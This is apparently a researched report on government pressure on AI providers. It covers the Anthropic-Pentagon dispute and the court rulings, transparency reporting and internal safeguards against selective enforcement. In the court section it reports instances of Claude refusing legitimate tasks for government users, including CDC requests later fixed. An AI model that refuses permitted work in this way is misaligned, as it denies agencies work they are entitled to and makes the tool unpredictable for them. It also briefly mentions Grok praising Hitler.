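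The officials would have a strong case if Anthropic had approved a similar surveillance contract for the FBI under Biden, or for a police force in a state run by Democrats, but the charge of selective enforcement would fail if it had refused those too. The officials did not compare the 2025 refusals with earlier cases, and Anthropic published no list of the requests it had refused. There may be few earlier requests to compare, since contractors who knew the policy had little reason to ask. Internal messages explaining the 2025 refusals would also help settle the matter.

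The officials' complaint was also mixed with an expectation of loyalty, which, according to Albergotti, the White House felt it was owed for promoting American AI companies abroad. An official who wants a company to be loyal and one who wants it to be even-handed will sometimes want the same exception, but only the second has a complaint about selective enforcement.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic was on much better terms with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth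 up to $200 million.

Anthropic also gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gave the public. By January 2026 its usage policy for defence customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without human involvement.

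Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two limits. It monitors ordinary customers with classifiers and can close their accounts, but it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model that the Pentagon had installed. The limits were contract terms, and Anthropic depended on the Pentagon to follow them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the demand a general procurement rule by ordering "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services. The rule helps the government's case because it applied to every AI supplier, not only Anthropic.

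Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to surveillance partly because he thought legislators had not written the law with AI in mind. For example, an agency could lawfully buy the location records of ten million phones. Before AI, it could not have employed enough analysts to work out who attends which church or political meeting. A model could do this for everyone in the records, and each step might still be legal. An "any lawful use" clause would permit this analysis, which Anthropic's terms would prohibit.

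Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which shuts a company out of defence work on security grounds, and keep it from working with other agencies and with companies tied to the Pentagon. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security.

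On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do so. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The ban and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, Trump posted that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have barred military contractors from using Claude even for work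 unrelated to defence.

Agencies with no part in the dispute obeyed at once. The Treasury, the State Department and the Federal Housing Finance Agency stopped using Claude. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

The paperwork followed the announcement. Michael finished a four-page memo justifying the designation on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. The determination relied on two statutes, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains:

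- **Section 3252 of Title 10** lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It defines the risk as one that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it.
- **Section 4713 of Title 41**, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, covers agencies' information technology and lets them bar subcontractors as well as direct suppliers. It refers to "any person", and in place of subverting it speaks of someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product.

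Congress required challenges under the 2018 law to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one there and one in a trial court in California.

Negotiations were still under way on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter of designation. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and said he thought they were "very close here".

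### What other providers accepted

By itself, the Pentagon's standard excludes only illegal uses. Anthropic's competitors agreed to it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

OpenAI's agreement goes further on paper, because it also restricts surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two subjects on which Anthropic refused to compromise. If the Pentagon accepted those limits from OpenAI, it is unclear why it fought Anthropic over the same subjects.

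The wording may explain part of it. OpenAI's limit applies to surveillance that is "unauthorized or unconstrained", so it would probably allow analysis of the ten million phones if a statute permitted it and the agency set some limits. The Pentagon could therefore sign OpenAI's terms and still do nearly everything it believes the law allows. Anthropic's ban also covered lawful mass surveillance.

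In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. OpenAI can answer that even modest limits in a signed contract restrain the Pentagon more than strict limits it won't agree to.

### Two courts, opposite answers

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

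Lin applied the usual test for retaliation. A company must show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, and the government must then show that it would have done the same without the speech. She relied heavily on the officials' own words. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk before the dispute became public.

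She also found that the technical case had failed. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a model does not change once installed, that the company cannot access it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government then shifted to arguing that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model.

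The D.C. Circuit, reviewing the section 4713 exclusion, took a different view and in April refused to suspend it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military supply during a war. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, and on 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined him.

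| | California trial court (Lin) | D.C. Circuit (majority) |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement, section 3252 designation | Section 4713 exclusion |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic criticised it in public | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Evidence of risk | Nothing specific to Anthropic except a loss of trust | Claude had refused government tasks and might do so again |
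| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate, with no urgent reason for delay | Prompt, with a fair chance to respond |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly all claims | The government |

The courts disagreed partly because the laws and measures under review differed. The 2018 statute covers "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an enemy. Lin also reviewed the ban on unrelated business, which the government's lawyers conceded no statute allowed, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

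The courts also interpreted similar facts differently. Katsas wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Lin examined one such episode from 2025, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Both descriptions can be true, because a refusal that the company later corrects still shows that a model's training can block legitimate public work, and an agency may not learn this until it needs an answer.

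Katsas and Lin differ in the same way in their accounts of a dispute over a military operation abroad. According to Katsas, the dispute left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin described what seems to be the same episode as a question an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor. Anthropic took no step to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

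The disagreement about motive is harder to explain away, because Hegseth relied on both statutes in the same week of the same dispute. Timing can't resolve it, because Anthropic refused the contract term and made its public criticism in the same statement, on 26 February.

The D.C. Circuit has good evidence that the refusal mattered. Hegseth tied his threat on 24 February to the clause, which was already department policy, and Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing its clearance. But Michael's memo explicitly complained about the press, and he was still trying to sign a contract with Anthropic just after calling it an unacceptable threat. The government's lawyers also told Lin that the Pentagon feared tampering "regardless of" its contractual rights, which suggests that signing would not have removed the stated risk.

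The refusal probably triggered the punishment, and the public criticism probably made it harsher. If so, the Pentagon would have dropped Claude even without the criticism, but it would not have needed to call Anthropic a security risk, and housing officials would have had no reason to delete their accounts.

### The dissent and the petition

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Republican presidents appointed all three judges, so the split did not follow party lines. At the May hearing, she had told Anthropic's lawyer that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by the company, while Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable.

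Her dissent depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean controlling or operating something skilfully, whatever the motive, so the word covers a supplier that openly restricts its product. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority's test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Henderson read the word alongside the neighbouring terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant hidden and hostile acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk.

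Her warning is hard to dismiss, because almost every software licence limits what the buyer may do. The majority's reading lets the Pentagon decide which licences are a danger, though it doesn't require the Pentagon to treat every licence as one.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the advance notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court rarely takes such cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably take this one. He counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The petition was still pending when he wrote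 on 20 November, and no ruling has been reported since.

In the meantime, the two rulings leave Anthropic in roughly the position that MeriTalk described in April. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, and its contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work. The contractors may use it for other customers, and civilian agencies may buy it.

### The case for the government's principle

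Voters elect a president and a Congress to decide how the country fights, and can remove them, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company may forbid a lawful military use, it has a say in national defence that no citizen gave it. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department of War, "not a tech company".

This argument applies even if one agrees with Anthropic's limits. Many people would welcome a ban on mass surveillance, but the next supplier might refuse to support the defence of an ally it dislikes, or drop a programme because its owner had quarrelled with the president. Someone who accepts a private veto because they approve of how one company uses it has to accept it from other companies too.

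The objection is stronger because only a few companies build the most capable models, while an army can buy trucks from many makers. Officials told Albergotti that Claude was sometimes the only top-tier model available for top-secret work. A dominant supplier's limit can amount to national policy until a competitor gets clearance. Albergotti also points out that an agency that buys Microsoft Office does not have to worry about which weapons it may list in Excel.

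A commander also needs to know before an operation what a tool will do. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But having to call a supplier during a missile attack would be a serious problem even if the supplier always said yes. The America First Policy Institute was the government's only outside supporter in the D.C. Circuit, but it is right to argue in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or restrict critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

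The argument is weak in its reliance on the word "lawful", because the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and courts may never see the programme. An "any lawful use" clause therefore lets the Pentagon decide which uses are allowed and gives it most of the power to review that decision. Congress could reduce the problem by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into statute, as some legislators have proposed. Elected officials would then set the limits, as the government's principle requires.

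### The case for the seller's principle

A company may decide which uses it will sell its product for, and a buyer who dislikes the terms may go elsewhere. Anthropic declined to supply its own model for autonomous weapons, but it didn't try to stop the Pentagon from building them or OpenAI from helping. Amodei's refusal left the Pentagon with one fewer supplier, and by Hegseth's own account it had many others.

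The maker also knows things about its product that the buyer doesn't. A cable manufacturer may refuse to certify a lifting cable for a load it hasn't tested, and this doesn't give it control of the building site. Anthropic made this kind of argument about autonomous weapons. Its argument about surveillance was more political, because it concerned what the government should do as well as what Claude could do reliably. But people may refuse work they consider wrong even when it is legal.

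A seller that refuses a buyer's terms has to accept losing the sale, and Anthropic did. The dispute is about the government's further measures. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the agreement's maximum value, and if refusing a request costs a seller that much, the buyer is doing more than bargaining. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and Lin's injunction stopped most of the harm, but the government did not rebut the estimate.

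If the government needed Claude, it could have tried to use the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to compel supply. Lin thought that bringing up this law contradicted the claim that Anthropic was a danger, since Hegseth would have been declaring the company essential. A defender of Hegseth can reply that an army might depend on a supplier it doesn't trust, and would then want to control or replace it. That explains the two threats, but not why Michael thought a deal was close after the designation, or why a White House team was discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new Mythos model by 17 April.

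The two principles conflict less than the dispute makes it seem. The government may insist on its terms and refuse to buy from anyone who rejects them. It can probably also tell its contractors to keep Claude out of the systems they build for the Pentagon, because a buyer can specify the parts in what it buys. Banning Claude from civilian agencies because of a military contract is much harder to defend as a purchasing decision, and forbidding unrelated private business is impossible to defend as one. The supply chain label falls between these, since it had the practical effect of a purchasing decision but also marked the company as a security threat.

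### Pressure on the other providers

Anthropic's treatment gave its competitors a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, but it doesn't prove that they accepted for that reason. Three days before Anthropic was punished, Hegseth told Amodei that no other vendor had raised Amodei's concerns. Some providers may simply agree with the Pentagon that lawful military use is the government's business. OpenAI reached its deal as the ban was imposed, so its negotiators had at least heard the threat, but its public principles are consistent with wanting the work on those terms anyway.

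More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, many of them afraid of being associated with it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised defence contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling doesn't require that, but a contractor that uses Claude in its accounts department has to prove that none of it reaches a Pentagon project, and switching to a competitor may be cheaper. Officials can therefore cause a provider to lose far more business than they can legally forbid.

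Competitors could see this happening. Trade associations that include many technology companies told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity, but their employers did not join under their own names. Companies often leave such briefs to their associations, so the companies' absence is only slight evidence of fear, though it is consistent with each company preferring not to be noticed.

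Before the public dispute, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on defence work in response to the Pentagon's demand, but it kept two. Outsiders can't tell how much of this was ordinary bargaining and how much was fear of losing the customer. If Anthropic had given up those two as well, there would have been no lawsuit, and the public would probably know as little about its negotiations as it does about its competitors'.

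Refusals are a poor measure of pressure, because pressure usually leaves a record only when a provider resists. Contract terms would be a better measure. By comparing each provider's defence contracts from before and after February 2026, a researcher could see which limits disappeared and whether the new ones merely repeat existing law. Researchers can't learn this from published usage policies, because a provider can write an exception into a contract that the public never sees.

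## What transparency reports reveal and leave out

When a provider gives in to pressure without a public dispute, outsiders have to rely on what it publishes about itself. Companies publish two kinds of transparency report. An enforcement report counts what the company did under its own rules, such as the accounts it banned and the appeals it granted. A government-requests report counts legal demands from officials, such as warrants for users' conversations and court orders to remove posts.

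Jawboning, or informal government pressure, usually doesn't show up in reports on government demands or on enforcement. A minister's phone call is not a legal demand, so the company doesn't have to count it as one. If the company then closes the account the minister complained about, the enforcement report counts the closure as an ordinary breach of the rules. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* defines "own-initiative" moderation as any action that no formal order or notice preceded, and a closure after a phone call would fit that definition. OpenAI also reports that EU governments sent it no formal orders in 2025, but that count would not include phone calls.

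Ban totals are too large to show whether a company closed a few hundred accounts under political pressure. If Anthropic had closed 500 accounts to please an official in the first half of 2026, those accounts would have made up 0.004% of its 11.4 million bans.

### From Google's first report to the EU database

Google published the first transparency report in 2010, counting governments' demands for user data and content removal. Twitter followed in 2012 and sent copies of the removal requests to Lumen, a public archive that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center maintains.

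Twitter's early counts of legal removal requests included those that led it to block a post in one country and those it turned down, but not those where it deleted the post for breaking its own rules. Twitter's *Providing more transparency into legal requests to remove content* explains that the company later added these. Automattic runs the blogging service WordPress.com, and its *Government Takedown Demands* also counts requests from agencies to check a post against Automattic's own policies, which is a common form of informal pressure. In the first half of 2025, Automattic removed content solely because of the government's demand in 4% of cases. In the rest, the content either stayed up or came down for another reason.

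Reports on companies' own enforcement came later. In 2018 a group of academics and civil-liberties organisations published the Santa Clara Principles, which ask companies to publish how many posts and accounts they act against, tell users why, and offer an appeal. A 2021 revision added government requests, asking companies to report which state body made each one and whether it cited the law or the company's own rules. A company that followed this would disclose many of the informal requests that other reports miss. The principles are voluntary, though, and when the researchers Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh checked large platforms' reports against them, they found mostly partial compliance.

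Since September 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required large platforms to send a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision to a public database. Earlier reports gave only totals covering six months or more, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) points out, so the database was the first large source on individual decisions.

### What researchers found in the EU database

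*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. It compared the statements with each other and with the platforms' own transparency reports, and found that a remarkable share were inconsistent, with X's the worst. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) cites other studies which found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the database. It also notes that the database form had no field to show that a platform had acted against an account rather than a post.

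Later work suggests that the platforms have not improved much. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined 1.58 billion entries from around the 2024 European elections and found that many of the earlier problems persisted, including vague categories and optional fields that platforms seldom filled in. The EU then introduced standard templates for the platforms' periodic reports, but *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that several platforms did not fully follow them.

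Even perfect entries would omit things that matter for selective enforcement. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) set ten questions that should be answerable from the record of a disputed decision, and found that the 35 fields in the EU form could fully cover only four. Because the database must exclude personal data, a researcher can learn that a platform removed a post for hate speech on a certain day, but not who wrote it or which party it served. According to the European Commission, platforms based 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms and conditions. Any decision that an official had quietly requested would probably be among them.

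### Twitter's compliance before and after its sale

Reports on government requests have been more useful because they let researchers compare Twitter before and after Musk bought it in October 2022. In 2021 Twitter acted on about half the legal demands to remove content. The South China Morning Post reported 54% for one six-month period.

Twitter stopped publishing regular transparency reports under Musk, but outsiders could still count the demands it had disclosed to Lumen. The news site Rest of World counted those from the six months after the sale and found that Twitter had received 971 demands from governments and courts, met 808 in full and 154 in part, and refused none, according to The Wire's *Twitter is complying with almost all government takedown and data demands*. Coda Story's *From Turkey to India, Twitter offers censorship on demand* suggests this was probably because Musk had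 dismissed most of the staff who examined whether such demands were legitimate.

X resumed its transparency reports in 2024. It acted on 71% of removal requests in the first half of that year, and on 68% of those from Turkey, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey ranks second globally in requests for content removal from X*. In the second half, it acted on 82% of 97,006 requests, and on 86% of those from Turkey, according to X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024*. X told a court that it complied with 91% of the Indian government's requests between January and June 2025, according to Thyagarajan's *Complied with 91% of 29,118 takedown requests*.

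These percentages don't form a single series. The Lumen count includes demands for user data as well as removals, and Japan alone sent 71% of the removal requests X received in the second half of 2024. Without Japan, X's rate for that period falls to 78%. A rate can also rise because governments send better-founded requests. The Indian figure is harder to reconcile with the others. In late 2024, India and all other countries outside Japan, Turkey, South Korea and the EU together sent X 11,047 removal requests. Either India's requests more than doubled within months, which is possible because the government had just opened its Sahyog portal, or X counted differently for the court. X also wanted to look compliant, because a judge had accused it of intending to ignore Indian law.

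Still, every measure since the sale is well above the 2021 level, so X has almost certainly become more compliant. Its new reports contain less information about why than Twitter's old ones did, and no figures on the demands it contested.

### What AI companies publish today

Among the large AI providers, only Anthropic publishes a worldwide total of banned accounts, but the total does not show why the number of bans changes. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and that users won 1,700 of 52,000 appeals, about 3%. In the next six months, the number of bans was almost eight times higher, and users won nearly 11% of their appeals. Both editions define a ban the same way. The rise could have come from a wave of automated sign-ups, stricter treatment of users in China, or more aggressive detection,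 and a breakdown by rule would help narrow down the cause. About 3.5% of banned users appealed in each period, so the higher success rate did not come from a rush of appeals.

OpenAI publishes such a breakdown, by rule, detection method and type of restriction, but only for the EU, where the law requires it. The figures need careful reading because OpenAI records warnings as suspensions and counts each action separately, so one upload can add both a removal and an account closure to the totals. Anthropic says the EU's templates are "not always suitable" for a service like its chatbot.

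OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on government requests for user data. OpenAI received 309 requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 209, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. It received 794 requests in the next six months, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic received 22 requests in the second half of 2025, plus seven requests to preserve data, and disclosed data in nine cases, according to its *Government Requests Report*. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and human-rights groups, expects police demands for chatbot logs to spread beyond the United States and Britain.

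Google, Meta and Microsoft publish long reports, but mostly about their older services. Google's EU report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not Gemini. X, which has the same owner as the chatbot Grok, publishes figures for its social network but none for Grok.

In the table, a dash means that no figure for the company's AI service is known to be public.

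| Company | Accounts banned | Appeals and reversals | Government requests for user data | Exceptions to the usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11.4 million (Jan–Jun 2026) | 398,000 appeals, 42,000 reversals | 22 (Jul–Dec 2025) | Programmes described, no count |
| OpenAI | EU only | EU only | 794 (Jan–Jun 2026) | Approval process described, no count |
| Google | – | – | Company-wide figures | – |
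| Meta | – | – | 374,516 across the company (Jan–Jun 2025) | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | Company-wide figures, twice a year | – |
| xAI | – | – | 20,925 for X (Jul–Dec 2024) | – |

The table has no column for informal contacts from officials because none of the six companies is known to publish them. Meta comes closest, by disclosing some information about formal requests. Meta's *Content restrictions* explains that when the company restricts a post because a government or court asked, it tells most users which authority was responsible, though not in India or Brazil.

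The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares what AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, partly because the researchers had made the indicators stricter. xAI tied for last place with a score of 14, and Microsoft declined to take part.

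Two indicators cover whether a company describes how it enforces its usage policy and whether it publishes enforcement statistics. The researchers dropped the indicators on whether a company justifies its decisions to users and lets them appeal, to make room for new ones. One new indicator covers a company's five largest government contracts, which would help identify customers with leverage. But none of the 100 indicators covers officials' requests to change a decision or the number of customers with exceptions. A company could therefore score 100 without disclosing enough for an outsider to test whether it enforces its rules selectively.

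### What a report would have to contain

An outsider would need four sets of figures, and each raises objections.

A more detailed transparency report would give the monthly number of warnings, suspensions and bans under each rule, broken down by whether the case began with a classifier, a user's complaint, a tip from another company or a report from an official. In a hypothetical case, outside tips normally lead to 40 bans a month for impersonation, but the number jumps to 500 after a minister's speech. That jump would be obvious in the breakdown but lost in a total of millions.

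Offenders could use the figures to learn which rules the company enforces poorly. The risk seems small if the company publishes six months late and keeps its detection thresholds secret, and the companies' threat reports already reveal more about their methods. The company would have to merge very small counts, which could identify a person. Cost is a weak objection, because OpenAI already compiles much of this for Europe. The counts still wouldn't show which political side each case served. An auditor would have to work that out from a sample, for the privacy reasons discussed earlier.

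To show its error rates, the company would publish the number of appeals and reversals for each rule, and the results of a fresh review of randomly chosen cases, including accounts it had left alone. The fresh review matters because 96% of the users Anthropic bans never appeal, and those who do may not be typical. X acknowledges that its enforcement figures may include mistaken decisions and don't count violations it missed. Meta announced in 2025 that it would start publishing figures on its mistakes (*Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*).

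Fresh review raises a serious privacy objection, because reviewers would read the conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. Sampling mostly from doubtful cases would reduce the number of these people but not eliminate the problem. Companies could also manipulate the appeal figures by rejecting more appeals, which would make them look more accurate. Publishing appeal results doesn't reduce users' privacy, so companies could start with that and leave the fresh review to an auditor who reports only the rates.

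The company would list how many exceptions customers requested and how many it granted, refused or withdrew, broken down by rule and type of customer. Such a list would have helped settle the two officials' complaint about Anthropic's refusal of requests from police contractors.

The main objection to publishing the number of exceptions is that an adversary could learn what an intelligence agency does with a model. US companies already publish the number of secret national security demands for user data only in broad ranges and after a delay. Anthropic reports between 0 and 99 for 2024. Ranges that broad would not show how often a company refuses exceptions, because one that had granted 12 and refused three would report 0–99 for both. For secret work, someone with a security clearance would have to check the real numbers. Ordinary policing and civilian agencies have a much weaker claim to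 secrecy, so companies could publish exact numbers for them.

A log of informal contacts from officials would give the date, the office, the request, and the company's decision before and after the contact. In July 2026 the Oversight Board proposed that AI companies disclose government requests that affect a model at any stage from training onwards, and tell users when informal pressure has influenced a refusal. Companies could feasibly tell users this when the refusal comes from a filter or a line in the system prompt, which they can trace to a request, but it is much harder when the model learned the refusal from thousands of training examples.

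Publishing every contact could discourage useful tips about fraud or foreign networks. A company could count routine tips by category and individually describe only the contacts that seek a particular decision about lawful content, a customer or a rule. It could withhold descriptions that would expose a live investigation.

Evasion is harder to deal with, because officials could telephone an executive at home or ask an ally to complain in public, as Loomer did about the Chicago Facebook group. The company would also decide what to log, and could record calls from its opponents while leaving out those from its friends. A company that went first would risk angering the officials it named, which may be why none has. But even an incomplete log could help a user. If it showed that a company had approved a use, heard from an official, and then reversed itself, the user would have two of the three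 facts that persuaded Judge Alonso in the Rosado case.

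## Safeguards a company can build for itself

Publishing a log lets outsiders learn about pressure after it has worked. A company can also require approval from several people for an official's request, and keep a written record of it. These safeguards are mostly simple, but AI companies have published little about which ones they use. Most of the evidence comes from Meta, because the Oversight Board recommended several of these safeguards and Meta had to respond publicly.

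### Definitions that two reviewers would read the same way

A reviewer can interpret an undefined term, such as "domestic surveillance" in Anthropic's 2025 policy, in a way that pleases or frustrates a minister. In August 2025, Anthropic admitted that its exceptions for police back-office and analytical tools also sometimes made it hard to tell what the policy permitted. The version in force since November 2026 gives examples of forbidden tracking, including facial recognition, predictive policing and monitoring in police investigations.

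A company can test a definition before adopting it by having two reviewers separately decide the same hundred past cases. Staff then rewrite any wording that led the reviewers to different answers. This would take a few days' work for each rule.

Narrow wording can leave gaps. A rule that covered only phone-tapping, for example, would miss the purchased location records that worried Amodei.

Whoever drafts a definition can also word it to favour one group. Under OpenAI's 2025 ban on "unauthorized" monitoring, a police force could often get the legal authority it needed and an activist group couldn't, so that one word might determine the outcome before a reviewer saw the case. A clear rule doesn't guarantee consistent enforcement either. Facebook had a clear limit of two strikes in 90 days, and staff got around it by deleting strikes.

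### Keeping government-affairs staff out of cases

When Ankhi Das opposed banning a BJP politician, she was also responsible for Facebook's relations with the Indian government. A company can avoid this conflict of interest by having trust and safety staff report to someone outside government affairs, such as the general counsel, and by barring government-affairs staff from seeing or discussing named cases. Those staff could still write general briefings, for example on the parties in a Malaysian election and the slurs each one uses.

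Meta has partly separated enforcement from public policy. It told the Oversight Board that its operations department, which doesn't report to public policy, runs the cross-check lists. But the legal and partnerships teams decide who qualifies for three of the six kinds of list, and partnerships staff have commercial relationships to protect. Meta also still consults public policy staff on cross-check decisions because they understand local conditions. Excluding them would deprive reviewers of that knowledge, and a small company may have only one employee who knows a given country well.

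Separation also fails at the top of the company, because an official who can't reach the reviewers can call the chief executive, who manages both departments.

### Hiding the customer's name

Software could remove the customer's name, email address and organisation from a case before a reviewer reads it. The reviewer would decide only whether the conduct broke the rule. A second employee who knows the customer's identity would then add the facts that legitimately depend on it, such as a court order or earlier violations.

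No AI company is known to have published a test of hiding customers' identities from the staff who review possible policy violations, but there is some evidence from academic peer review. At a computer science conference in 2017, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin sent each paper to some reviewers who could see the authors' names and some who couldn't. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from leading universities.

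Hiding users' names from reviewers works less well for influence operations, where reviewers often need to know who the user really is. The text may also reveal the user's politics, since a request for a leaflet against a Republican mayor probably doesn't come from a Republican. A company can measure this by asking reviewers to guess each user's politics. If they are usually right even without names, the company can swap the parties in a sample of cases, give the two versions to different reviewers and compare their decisions.

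### Two approvals and a written reason

At Facebook, someone identified only as "Policy/Leadership" could delete a strike without explanation. A better procedure would require two people from different departments to approve each exception. They would record which rule it sets aside, what the customer may do, the legal authority, the safeguards, whether an official requested it, and when it expires. The software would not apply the exception until both had signed. Staff would also have to give a written reason for each refusal. Otherwise, they could avoid the paperwork by refusing, and nobody could check a complaint like the one about police contractors.

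The Oversight Board recommended that more than one employee, from different teams, approve each addition to Meta's cross-check lists. Meta objected that staff often had to add people quickly, and relied instead on training, quality checks and yearly audits. The objection is reasonable for a list covering many thousands of accounts, but much weaker for government exceptions to an AI usage policy, because companies usually negotiate those over weeks or months.

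xAI's experience shows the limits of a second approval. It promised to review all changes to Grok's instructions after the "white genocide" episode, but the company itself approved the one that preceded Grok's praise of Hitler. A second signature can stop one employee acting alone, but it does little if both signatories want the same thing as their boss.

### One channel for officials

A company could publish a single address for officials' requests and require any employee who receives one elsewhere to forward it there within a day. The staff who manage the address would log each request and give reviewers only the facts of the case, without the name of the office that sent it. Reviewers would still receive a police tip about a fraud ring and would judge it on the evidence.

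A company can count requests of this kind. Meta does so for the European Union, reporting how many requests member states sent about content that allegedly broke Meta's rules or local law. But it declined to do the same worldwide for health misinformation, one of the most disputed subjects. The Oversight Board had asked for a section listing each government's requests to review such content, by agency, with the number Meta accepted and rejected. Meta pointed to its existing reports, which do not single out these requests, and marked the recommendation "complete".

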